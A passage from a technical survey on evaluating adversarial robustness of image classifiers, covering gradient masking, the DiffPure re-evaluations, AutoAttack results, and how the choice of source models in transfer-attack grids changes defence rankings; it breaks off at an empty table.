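Training on the repaired attack did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained on random-step examples classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with twenty steps of PGD. Ensemble Adversarial Training takes some of its training examples from other, fixed models, so that changes to the weights being trained cannot weaken the attack.

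### Gradient masking as a general problem

Training caused the gradient masking in the defended Inception v3. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and called the result obfuscated gradients. They found three causes, each with its own remedy.

Some defences contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker can run the real operation when computing the output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a filter that returns nearly the same image, the simplest approximation is to compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

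Other defences use randomness, which the attacker can counter with expectation over transformation. A third group runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Against these defences, the attacker can search over different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

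Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy, about what its developers had reported.

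Athalye and colleagues include the diagonal check in their list of warning signs. Black-box attackers have only part of the access to the model that white-box attackers have, so if black-box attacks do better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Other signs are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and that a larger budget does not help the attacker. They warn that these signs may not catch every case.

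Carlini and colleagues include the same rule in their evaluation checklist, that white-box attacks should do strictly better than black-box ones. When they do not, the evaluator should collect the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded, look for anything they have in common, and find out why the white-box attack failed on them. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing the attacks image by image. A white-box attack that leaves 50% accuracy looks better than a transfer attack that leaves 60%, but the transfer attack may still have succeeded on images where the white-box attack failed.

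The rule applies to attackers, not to particular algorithms. An attacker with the target's weights can also train a source model and use its examples, so the best white-box attack is never weaker than the best transfer attack. A single run of PGD has no such guarantee, which is why the check is useful.

### The DiffPure case

The defence DiffPure shows how far a diagonal cell can fall as attacks improve. Nie, Guo and colleagues built it from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps (*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022). DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, which should mask the attacker's change. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

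This design is random and runs a network many times in succession, both of which are causes of obfuscated gradients. Attacking it also takes a lot of memory, because the memory needed for a full gradient grows with the number of denoising steps. Evaluations of earlier purifiers had avoided this problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole defence with the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate images rather than storing them, and averaged over 20 random draws.

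On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison reached 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 44.39% and its closest competitor 39.25%.

Transfer attacks then raised doubts. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 23 such attacks against nine defences on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. Transferred PGD examples fooled DiffPure on only 13.1% of images, little more than the 8.3% it misclassified when they were unaltered. But RFA∞, which computes its examples on an adversarially trained source, succeeded on 69.4% of images, and CDA, which trains a separate network to generate the changes, succeeded on 62.0%.

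Zhao and colleagues suggest that both attacks produce smooth patterns that DiffPure's noise does not remove. They conclude that the defence gives "a false sense of security".

DiffPure's accuracy under RFA∞ was 30.6%, well below the 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported under white-box attack. The two numbers are not a proper diagonal check, though, because the test conditions differed. Zhao and colleagues allowed four times the budget, which favours the attacker, and used 5,000 images that four undefended networks had all classified correctly, which favours the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be useful research but does not break the defence. The transfer results were a good reason to distrust the 44.39%, but they did not contradict it.

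Stronger white-box attacks at the original CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 showed that earlier attacks had overestimated DiffPure's robustness. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, which uses approximate gradients, and 71.29% under the attack of Nie and colleagues. Two re-evaluations in 2023 lowered it to 53.52% and 51.13%, the lower figure coming from the method in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

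Li and colleagues then ran PGD for 200 steps with exact gradients through the whole defence, averaged over 20 random draws at each step, and reached 45.83%. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped.

All five figures are white-box accuracies for the same defence and budget, yet they differ by more than 35 points. The fall also reverses the original ranking, because the adversarially trained networks of the same architecture in Nie and colleagues' comparison scored between 59.18% and 65.24%, above 45.83%.

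Part of the original advantage seems to have come from randomness that hindered the attack. Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure with deterministic denoising steps. Its accuracy under attack was 39.86%, 31 points below the random version, which they took as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. But when Li and colleagues compared random and deterministic denoising under their better attack, the gap was under 5 points, 45.83% against 41.21%.

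*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using attacks in which the attacker knows the randomness. It finds that these defences mostly rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and have little ability to remove the attacker's change.

The early figures lasted partly because the attacks took so much computing time. In *Keep It Real*, an attack on a diffusion purifier processed only 16 images a day on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, describes attacks that save memory by computing the gradient one segment of the denoising chain at a time, and it treats diffusion purifiers as breakable by attacks that use the full chain.

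Attackers who can make smooth changes of any size do better still. *TARO* (2026) reports that a low-frequency attack called DiffBreak reduced a DiffPure variant's accuracy to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so this result is not an upper bound on the variant's robust accuracy at 8/255.

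## Defences that pass the diagonal check and still fail

A target can pass the diagonal check because the white-box attack is strong, or because both attacks are weak and the transfer attack is weaker. Developers have cited passing the check as evidence that their defence does not mask its gradients. Better attacks have since removed most of the reported accuracy of some of these defences.

### What a pass leaves open

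In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a measure of how much an attack misses. They call it the model's obscurity to the attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

L(θ) is the model's average loss on the worst allowed version of each image, and L̂(θ, f) is its average loss on the versions that attack f finds. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals the accuracy under attack f minus the robust accuracy R*. This is how many percentage points the attack overstates the model's robustness by.

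We usually can't compute obscurity exactly because it depends on R*, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. If one attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy and another leaves it with 20%, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 40 percentage points.

Write O[s,t] for target t's obscurity to the attack computed on source s. Each cell in the target's column is then

A[s,t] = R*(t) + O[s,t]

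A target model t passes the diagonal check if its accuracy under white-box attack, A[t,t], is no higher than its accuracy under transfer attack from a source model s, A[s,t]. Subtracting the target's robust accuracy, R*(t), from both sides gives O[t,t] ≤ O[s,t]. A pass therefore shows only that accuracy under white-box attack overstates robust accuracy by no more than accuracy under transfer attack does. For example, a target that keeps 49% accuracy under white-box attack and 72% under transfer attack passes whether its robust accuracy is 49% or zero.

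### Pushing the classes apart

Those are roughly the figures for a defence that Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because a network's features for different classes lie too close together. Features are the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers and uses to choose a class. A small change to the image moves its features slightly, which can be enough to move them into another class's region.

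A longer version of the work, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense* (2020), explains the geometry. The allowed changes to an image produce a region of possible features. If no region extends more than λ from its centre, and features of different classes are more than 2λ apart, the regions of different classes cannot overlap, so no allowed change could turn one class into another.

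To create this separation, Mustafa and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

L_PC = Σᵢ { ‖fᵢ − w(yᵢ)‖² − 1/(k−1) · Σⱼ ( ‖fᵢ − w(j)‖² + ‖w(yᵢ) − w(j)‖² ) }, with the inner sum over all classes j other than yᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature vector of image i, yᵢ is its class, w(j) is a learned centre for class j, and k is the number of classes. The first part of the loss pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class. The rest pushes the features away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. Training applies the same loss at several depths of the network, through small side branches.

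The argument works only if λ stays small, and nothing in this loss limits it. Doubling every feature would double both the distance between classes and λ. Mustafa and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training, which does limit how far an attack can move the features, at least for the attack used in training.

Their CIFAR-10 grid has four models, each serving as both source and target. The defended model's own column is:

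| Source | Accuracy of the defended model (%) |
|---|---|
| Three other models | 88.80, 72.53 and 71.72 |
| The defended model itself | **49.10** |

The diagonal cell is the lowest by more than 22 points. Mustafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the defence did not mask its gradients, and the longer version of their paper repeats the claim.

Their white-box attack was PGD with ten steps of ε/10 each. If such an attack starts at the original image, a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go the same way. A single step in the wrong direction leaves it at most 0.8ε from its original value, so the attack had no spare steps to correct an early mistake.

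### The four attacks in AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested the defence. They list its reported accuracy as 32.32%, but measured 0.28% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The AutoAttack tool runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune for a new model. Three of the four use gradients.

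**APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. The first steps have size 2ε, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. APGD-CE reduced the defended model's accuracy to 8.16%.

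**Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient is almost zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero. A network can cause this problem without changing any of its decisions, simply by multiplying its output scores by a large number. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, removes the effect of scale:

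DLR(x, y) = −( z(y) − max z(i) ) / ( z(π₁) − z(π₃) ), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

In this formula, z(i) is the output score for class i, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. The targeted variant left the defence with 1.13% accuracy, compared with 4.54% for the untargeted form.

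**Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a mistake, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat, and moves the image towards it. The attack succeeds if the change fits within the budget. It reduced accuracy to 0.71%.

Square Attack is a query attack that makes random square-shaped changes to the image and uses the model's output scores to decide which to keep. It needs no gradient. With 5,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 33.91%.

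AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds, so robust accuracy can fall to 0.28%, lower than under the best single attack.

The next table compares this defence with four others from Croce and Hein's survey. Feature scattering is a form of adversarial training that perturbs a batch of images jointly. The max-Mahalanobis loss replaces cross-entropy, here without adversarial training. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. The last row is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Figures are accuracies in per cent at 8/255, or at 0.031 for k-winners-take-all.

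| Defence | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| K-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

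Each attack fails badly against at least one defence. APGD-CE barely lowers the accuracy of the max-Mahalanobis network, which has a clean accuracy of 93.52%, while the other two gradient attacks, APGD-DLR and FAB, defeat the network completely. FAB has no effect on k-winners-take-all, against which random search works best. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 deterministic models had lower accuracy than reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

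### Why plain PGD missed so much

Croce and Hein also broke the model from Mustafa and colleagues with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy fell to 17.04% with a step size of ε/10, as in the original evaluation, to 13.79% with ε/4, and to 4.39% with 2ε. A good part of the original overestimate came from running too few steps, and much of the rest came from the step size.

For most models in the survey, 2ε is the least effective of the three step sizes. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, PGD with a step of 2ε left 46.46% accuracy, while the other two versions left 44.93% and 44.83%. Croce and Hein suggest that where the largest step is clearly the most effective, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient search, and PGD with very long steps works as a kind of informed random search. If so, the defence masked its gradients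 after all.

These results also test the diagonal check more cleanly than the original grid does, because the model, images and budget are the same throughout. White-box PGD with steps of ε/10 left 17.04% accuracy, and the black-box Square Attack left 33.91%. The white-box attack reduced accuracy by almost 17 points more, so the model passes the check. But its robust accuracy is at most 0.28%, so its obscurity to that PGD attack is at least 16.76 points.

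### Which version Croce and Hein tested

The 0.28% probably does not belong to the model in the grid. Croce and Hein's appendix describes their copy as a publicly available ResNet-110 with a clean accuracy of 89.16%, and does not specify how its developers trained it. Mustafa and colleagues list a version without adversarial training on their code page, and the PGD-trained version appears in their papers. The accuracies, in per cent, point to the version without adversarial training:

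| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Version without adversarial training | 89.55 | 31.10 |
| Version trained on PGD examples | 91.9 | 46.7 |
| Croce and Hein's copy | 89.16 | 32.32 (as reported) |

The grid seems to show the PGD-trained version, since its 88.80% cell matches a result that Mustafa and colleagues give for that version elsewhere. But they give the version's white-box accuracy as 49.10% in the grid and 46.7% elsewhere. Croce and Hein warn on the *AutoAttack* code page that a reported accuracy may come from a different model trained with the same defence.

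The 0.28% is therefore not a proven upper bound for the model in the grid. It shows that the loss on its own gave almost no robustness, and that ten small PGD steps could fail to reveal this. Adversarial training may have added some real robustness, since the max-Mahalanobis loss scored 0.00% without it and 43.48% with it. Adversarial training does not always make a defence robust, however. Another defence, which trains three networks to disagree with each other, scored 0.00% and 1.02% in its two versions.

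### Feature scattering also passed

In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) used the same check on a different kind of adversarial training, in which the training examples take style and content from an image of another class. They computed transfer attacks on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one, and compared their defence with feature scattering.

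Feature scattering kept between 79.5% and 89.0% accuracy under these transfer attacks. Under 100-step white-box attacks, it kept 68.6% with the cross-entropy loss and 60.6% with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Both figures are well below the transfer range, so the defence passes the diagonal check comfortably. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 36.64% on what is almost certainly the same network, so even the stronger of the two white-box attacks had overstated its robustness by at least 24 points.

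The diagonal check would have flagged feature scattering if it had included a query attack. Square Attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 59.12%, well below the 68.6% under ordinary white-box PGD. The transfer attacks were much weaker than Square Attack, so they didn't reveal the problem. The check depends on having a strong black-box attack to compare with the diagonal.

Naseer and colleagues report that their own defence kept at least 81.6% accuracy under transfer attack and 71.8% under their strongest white-box attack. It also passed two other tests for gradient masking, since PGD was stronger than one-step FGSM and accuracy kept falling as the budget grew. The results for feature scattering are a good reason to doubt the 71.8%. Another is that the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey, published the same year, reached only 59.53% under AutoAttack. The defence was not on RobustBench's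 CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. Naseer and colleagues also used the 46.7% from Mustafa and colleagues as a baseline.

### The undefended model as the only source

Many defences add a component to an existing classifier, and the easiest source model to use is the classifier without that component. This source is less demanding than the weights it shares with the target suggest, because the attack is computed without the added component and nothing in its objective favours changes that would survive it. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy under transfer attack, depending on how similar the source is to it.

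PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, is a defence of this kind. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is under the training data. Before classification, PixelDefend changes the image, within a limit, to make it more probable, which should undo the attacker's work. Song and colleagues tried a gradient attack on the whole system and transfer attacks from the undefended network. The gradient attack was impractical because the gradients vanished on their way back through the many steps of purification, and the strongest attack was FGSM transferred from the undefended network. (By the diagonal check, this was already a warning sign.)

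When Uesato and colleagues repeated the transfer attack on their own implementation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at a budget of 8 out of 255. They then attacked the whole system with SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs alone and so doesn't need to differentiate the purifier. At each step, SPSA picks a random pattern of small increases and decreases across all the pixels. It measures the loss with the pattern added and with it subtracted, then uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient.

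SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, more than 65 points lower than the transfer attack did. Because SPSA needs so much computation, Uesato and colleagues thought a longer search might find more adversarial examples, so even this figure may overstate the defence's robustness.

The high-level guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues did worse still, although its gradients worked. This defence trains a network to clean the image so that the classifier's scores return to what they were before the attack. It won a 2017 competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks, whose designers did not know the defence. Liao and colleagues computed the attacks for their "white-box" evaluation on the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues replicated the defence and found that it kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under such an attack at a budget of 2 out of 255. When they joined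 the denoiser and the classifier into one network and ran ordinary PGD on it, accuracy fell to 0%.

Adversarial training was much more robust in the same study. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of all the images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", which is fair because two attacks can share a weakness. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, so it found only a few more adversarial examples than PGD had.

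### How evaluators test defences now

AutoAttack has become the standard first test. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. A separate version for randomised defences averages each gradient over 20 random draws. Since 2021, the code has also included warnings for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

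RobustBench gives two accuracies for each defence, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest known attack. As of April 2026, the top model on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes of up to 8/255 is a large network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy by both measures.

The model in second place has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It is the top network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which sets some of the variation in the network's features to zero. Its AutoAttack score is about 1.6 points above that of the network without MeanSparse, but when evaluators used BPDA to get a gradient through the new operation, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. MeanSparse also appeared to raise the accuracy of another network on the leaderboard from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the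 modified attack reduced it to 68.94%.

These are adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. The designer finds which part of the defence obstructs the standard attack and changes the loss, the gradient or the search to get around it. Software can automate some of this work by trying many combinations, but breaking a new defence may require an idea that is not among them. Earlier attacks on DiffPure, which had also done well under AutoAttack, lacked an exact gradient through the whole purifier.

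Sometimes an evaluation overstates robustness only because it lacks a transfer attack. One defence on RobustBench adds a block based on differential equations to an existing adversarially trained network. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack, but falls to 64.20% when adversarial examples computed on the original network are added. For about 7% of the test images, then, the transferred examples succeeded where all four parts of AutoAttack had failed.

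Giving an attack more computation can also expose a weakness. K-winners-take-all had 18.50% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, but 7.40% when evaluators added 30 restarts of Square Attack. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another model, which combined the same defence with adversarial training.

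## How the choice of source models changes the ranking

The defence built on differential equations lost seven points of accuracy when evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the network it was made from. Examples from another source model might have reduced its accuracy by more or less. The choice of source can also change which of two defences looks better, because a defence may resist attacks from one kind of model far better than attacks from another.

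### Three influences on one cell

An off-diagonal cell reflects how good the source is for making attacks, how well the target resists attacks in general, and how well this particular source suits this particular target. The cell can be written as a sum:

A[s,t] = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s,t)

Here μ is the average of all the cells. The source effect a(s) is the average of row s minus μ, and it is negative for a source whose examples reduce accuracy more than average. The target effect b(t) is the average of column t minus μ, and it is positive for a target that is more accurate than average across the sources. The interaction c(s,t) is what remains of a cell's accuracy after subtracting μ, a(s) and b(t). It is negative when examples transfer from s to t better than the row and column averages predict, and it sums to zero along every row and column.

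Only b(t) describes the defence. If an evaluator tests two defences, P and Q, on examples from the same source, μ and a(s) cancel:

A[s,P] − A[s,Q] = b(P) − b(Q) + c(s,P) − c(s,Q)

With a single source, the evaluator has one measured difference and cannot divide it between the b terms and the c terms. If P leads by 10 points, P may be more robust, or the two models may be equally robust and the source's attacks may happen to transfer better to Q. A second source gives a second difference, and any disagreement between the two comes from the interaction or from sampling error. Even with many sources, b(t) is only an average over the sources in the grid, so it changes when the evaluator adds or removes some. It is also not the robust accuracy R*(t).

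An attack's success can depend heavily on how the source and target are paired. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested 60 networks that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated, using each one as the source against the other 59. Attacks succeeded more often when source and target shared an architecture or training data, but the size of each advantage depended on the attack. A sum of source and target effects fitted to one attack's results may therefore not hold for another. Mamede and colleagues warn that a low success rate may be due to a badly matched source rather than a robust target.

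### A ranking that reverses

The 128-cell ImageNet grid of Awad and colleagues is well suited to separating these terms because both its sources and its targets include undefended and adversarially trained networks. They used the momentum integrated gradients (MIG) attack with a budget of 16/255. MIG averages the gradients over 20 versions of the current image, from nearly black to full brightness, whereas PGD uses only the gradient at the image itself. MIG then multiplies each averaged gradient by the corresponding pixel value and adds momentum. In their tests, MIG examples transferred better than PGD examples between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

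The next table shows the average accuracies in per cent.

| Sources | Adversarially trained targets | Undefended targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.09 | 32.88 | +15.21 |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 | −13.42 |
| Average of the two rows | 30.63 | 29.73 | +0.90 |

An evaluator who had only undefended sources would conclude that adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by 15.21 points, while one who had only adversarially trained sources would conclude that it lowers it by 13.42 points. Changing the sources shifts the difference by 28.63 points.

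In the sum, μ is 30.18. The source effect adds 10.31 points for undefended sources and subtracts 10.31 for adversarially trained ones. The interaction adds or subtracts 7.16 points in every cell, and four times this figure is the swing of 28.63, apart from rounding. The target effect, the only term that describes the defence, is 0.45 points in either direction. It is this small because the sources are split evenly between the two kinds. With three undefended sources for every adversarially trained one, the same results would give adversarial training a lead of about 8 points.

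The ranking of the eight adversarially trained targets also changes with the source model. The vision transformer ViT-Base/16 is the most accurate of them on examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, at 21.50%, but the least accurate on examples from an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny, a smaller network of the same family, at 6.90%.

Awad and colleagues attribute the strength of adversarially trained sources to the features these networks learn. They mapped which pixels influenced the output of two versions of DenseNet-121. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the shape features should mislead any network that recognises ostriches by their shape. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images.

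### Clean accuracy and white-box accuracy

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which explains the negative difference in the table more simply than a special weakness of adversarially trained models to each other's attacks would. On the unaltered test images, the eight undefended targets average 78.3% and the eight adversarially trained ones 64.3%. Attacks from adversarially trained sources lower these averages by 51.7 and 51.2 points respectively, so the 13-point deficit under attack is almost the same as the deficit on unaltered images.

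As a share of clean accuracy, the loss is still larger for the adversarially trained targets (80% against 66%), so the answer depends on the measure. Attacks from undefended sources lowered accuracy by 45.4 points on the undefended targets and by only 16.2 on the adversarially trained ones. On either measure, adversarial training protected these networks well against undefended sources but gave them no advantage against adversarially trained ones.

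The targets also probably had little robustness to compare at this budget. Awad and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, a variant of the usual method that needs less computation. It trains the network on each batch of images four times in a row, each time using a single gradient computation to update both the weights and the changes to the pixels. The training budget was 2/255, only an eighth of the grid's.

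The white-box results only go up to a budget of 5/255, where PGD with 20 steps leaves the eight adversarially trained targets with an average accuracy of 10.1%. Every change allowed at 5/255 is also allowed at the grid's budget of 16/255, so their robust accuracy there can't be much above 10%. (The bound is approximate because the white-box test used 50,000 images and the grid 2,000.) The 48.09% in the table therefore overstates their robust accuracy by roughly 38 points or more. Even the 13.16% is higher than the 10.1% left by the white-box attack at less than a third of the budget. Both groups of targets would probably lose nearly all their accuracy to a white-box attack at 16/255, so the reversal is weak evidence about which group is more robust.

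### RobustBlack

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 images at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. They targeted two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Nine of the attacks rely on transfer alone. The other four use queries, and two of those also use source models. All the source models in this test were undefended.

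The attacks rarely succeeded against the defended network. MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps with momentum, had a success rate of 57.77% against the undefended ResNet-50 and 1.53% against the adversarially trained one. LGV, a stronger attack, had rates of 90.11% and 1.33%. Square Attack, which uses no source model, was the most successful attack on a defended ResNet-50, at about 16%. Increasing the budget to 16/255 raised the success rate of MI-FGSM to 88.79% on the undefended network, but only to 10.52% on the defended one. Awad and colleagues also found that attacks from undefended sources did relatively little damage to adversarially trained targets.

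Djilani and colleagues then tested nine defended models from RobustBench (eight, according to their abstract). At 4/255, no attack that used undefended sources succeeded on more than 5% of images against any of them, while white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 25% to 51%. With only those transfer attacks, all nine models would have looked almost perfectly robust.

For most attacks, they next replaced the undefended WideResNet-101-2 source with a defended network of the same architecture. For the two attacks that use several sources, they also added a defended Swin-B, a type of vision transformer. The average success rate rose by 6.42 points against four defended targets but fell by 35.19 points against an undefended ResNet-50.

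The table below gives the MI-FGSM results in per cent. The second column is the target's accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The last two columns are the transfer attack's success rates, where lower is better for the target.

| Target | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Success from undefended source | Success from defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | not given | 51.62 | 15.96 |
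| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 25.32 | 0.98 | 12.44 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 58.48 | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L ensemble | 58.50 | 2.00 | 7.59 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 59.56 | 0.51 | 8.94 |

With the undefended source, the ensemble is the least robust of the four defended targets, and the attack succeeds against it twice as often as against the small ResNet-18. With the defended source, the ensemble is the most robust and ResNet-18 the least. ResNet-18 is also last under AutoAttack, by a wide margin. The ensemble combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suggest that undefended sources do well against it because they resemble the ordinary network. The ensemble's first place also depends on the attack, since it ranks only third under TREMBA, which combines source models with queries, even when the sources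 include defended models.

Two further results support the idea that a source works best when its robustness matches the target's. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust targets' gradients align better with those of robust sources than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures are very different. Better alignment should make transfer easier, as the sum of gradient terms for a small FGSM step suggests.

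LGV made a robust source behave like an undefended one, because it trains the source further at a high learning rate before attacking, which removed the robustness. It collects several versions of the weights during this training, and when Djilani and colleagues tested ten such versions of their robust source, all had an accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. Another attack, GHOST, randomly varies the strength of some connections instead, and the ten versions it produced from the same source had an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack. GHOST examples fooled the defended ResNet-18 on 14.15% of images and the undefended ResNet-50 on 17.95%, while LGV examples fooled them on 2.78% and 81.34%, respectively.

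### Why the studies disagree about undefended targets

The two grids give conflicting results on whether defended or undefended source models produce more harmful attacks on undefended targets. In Awad and colleagues' grid, attacks from adversarially trained sources left undefended targets with 26.58% accuracy, compared with 32.88% for attacks from undefended sources. In Djilani and colleagues' grid, attacks from defended sources were much less harmful than attacks from undefended ones.

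The budget probably explains much of the conflict. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran plain PGD at both budgets on ImageNet images that all the compared models classified correctly. At 16/255, examples from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended networks on an average of 6.2% of images, while examples from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four undefended networks on 78.5%. At 4/255, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on only 5.6%. They fooled their own source on 32.2%, so most of them failed even as white-box attacks.

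Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that attacks at 16/255 can succeed by damaging the picture's content, without exploiting a weakness that the models share. Every source in each comparison had the same budget, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. The source also determines what the change does. If adversarially trained networks direct the attack at the object's shape, 16/255 may be enough to spoil features that every classifier needs, while 4/255 is not.

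This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also differ in other ways. The Swin-B and the ResNet-50 have different architectures. Awad and colleagues also trained their networks with a small budget and a method that needs little compute, whereas Djilani and colleagues chose highly robust models and leave open how mildly robust ones would behave.

At the smaller budget of 4/255, attacks from defended sources still transfer better to defended targets than attacks from undefended sources, but the success rates are low. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained networks with PGD examples generated on one another. These succeeded on 5.8% of images on average, compared with 0.4% for examples transferred from an undefended ResNet-50 to its adversarially trained counterpart. White-box attacks on the same four networks succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images.

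They also suggest dividing each transfer success rate by the target's white-box success rate, which partly removes the effect of the target's own robustness. Examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B on 8.4% of images and the ConvNeXt-B on 1.4%, a sixfold difference. Dividing by the white-box rates of 42.0% and 14.2% gives 20% and 10%, so much of the original difference came from the ViT-B being easier to attack in general.

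### A game about hiding the defence

If sources work best against targets of the same kind, defended or undefended, an attacker benefits from knowing which kind of target to expect. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* models this as a game in which the attacker chooses a defended or undefended source and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, which the defender tries to minimise. The error rates come from tests of nine attacks, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

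For VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack, the average error rates in per cent are:

| Source | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
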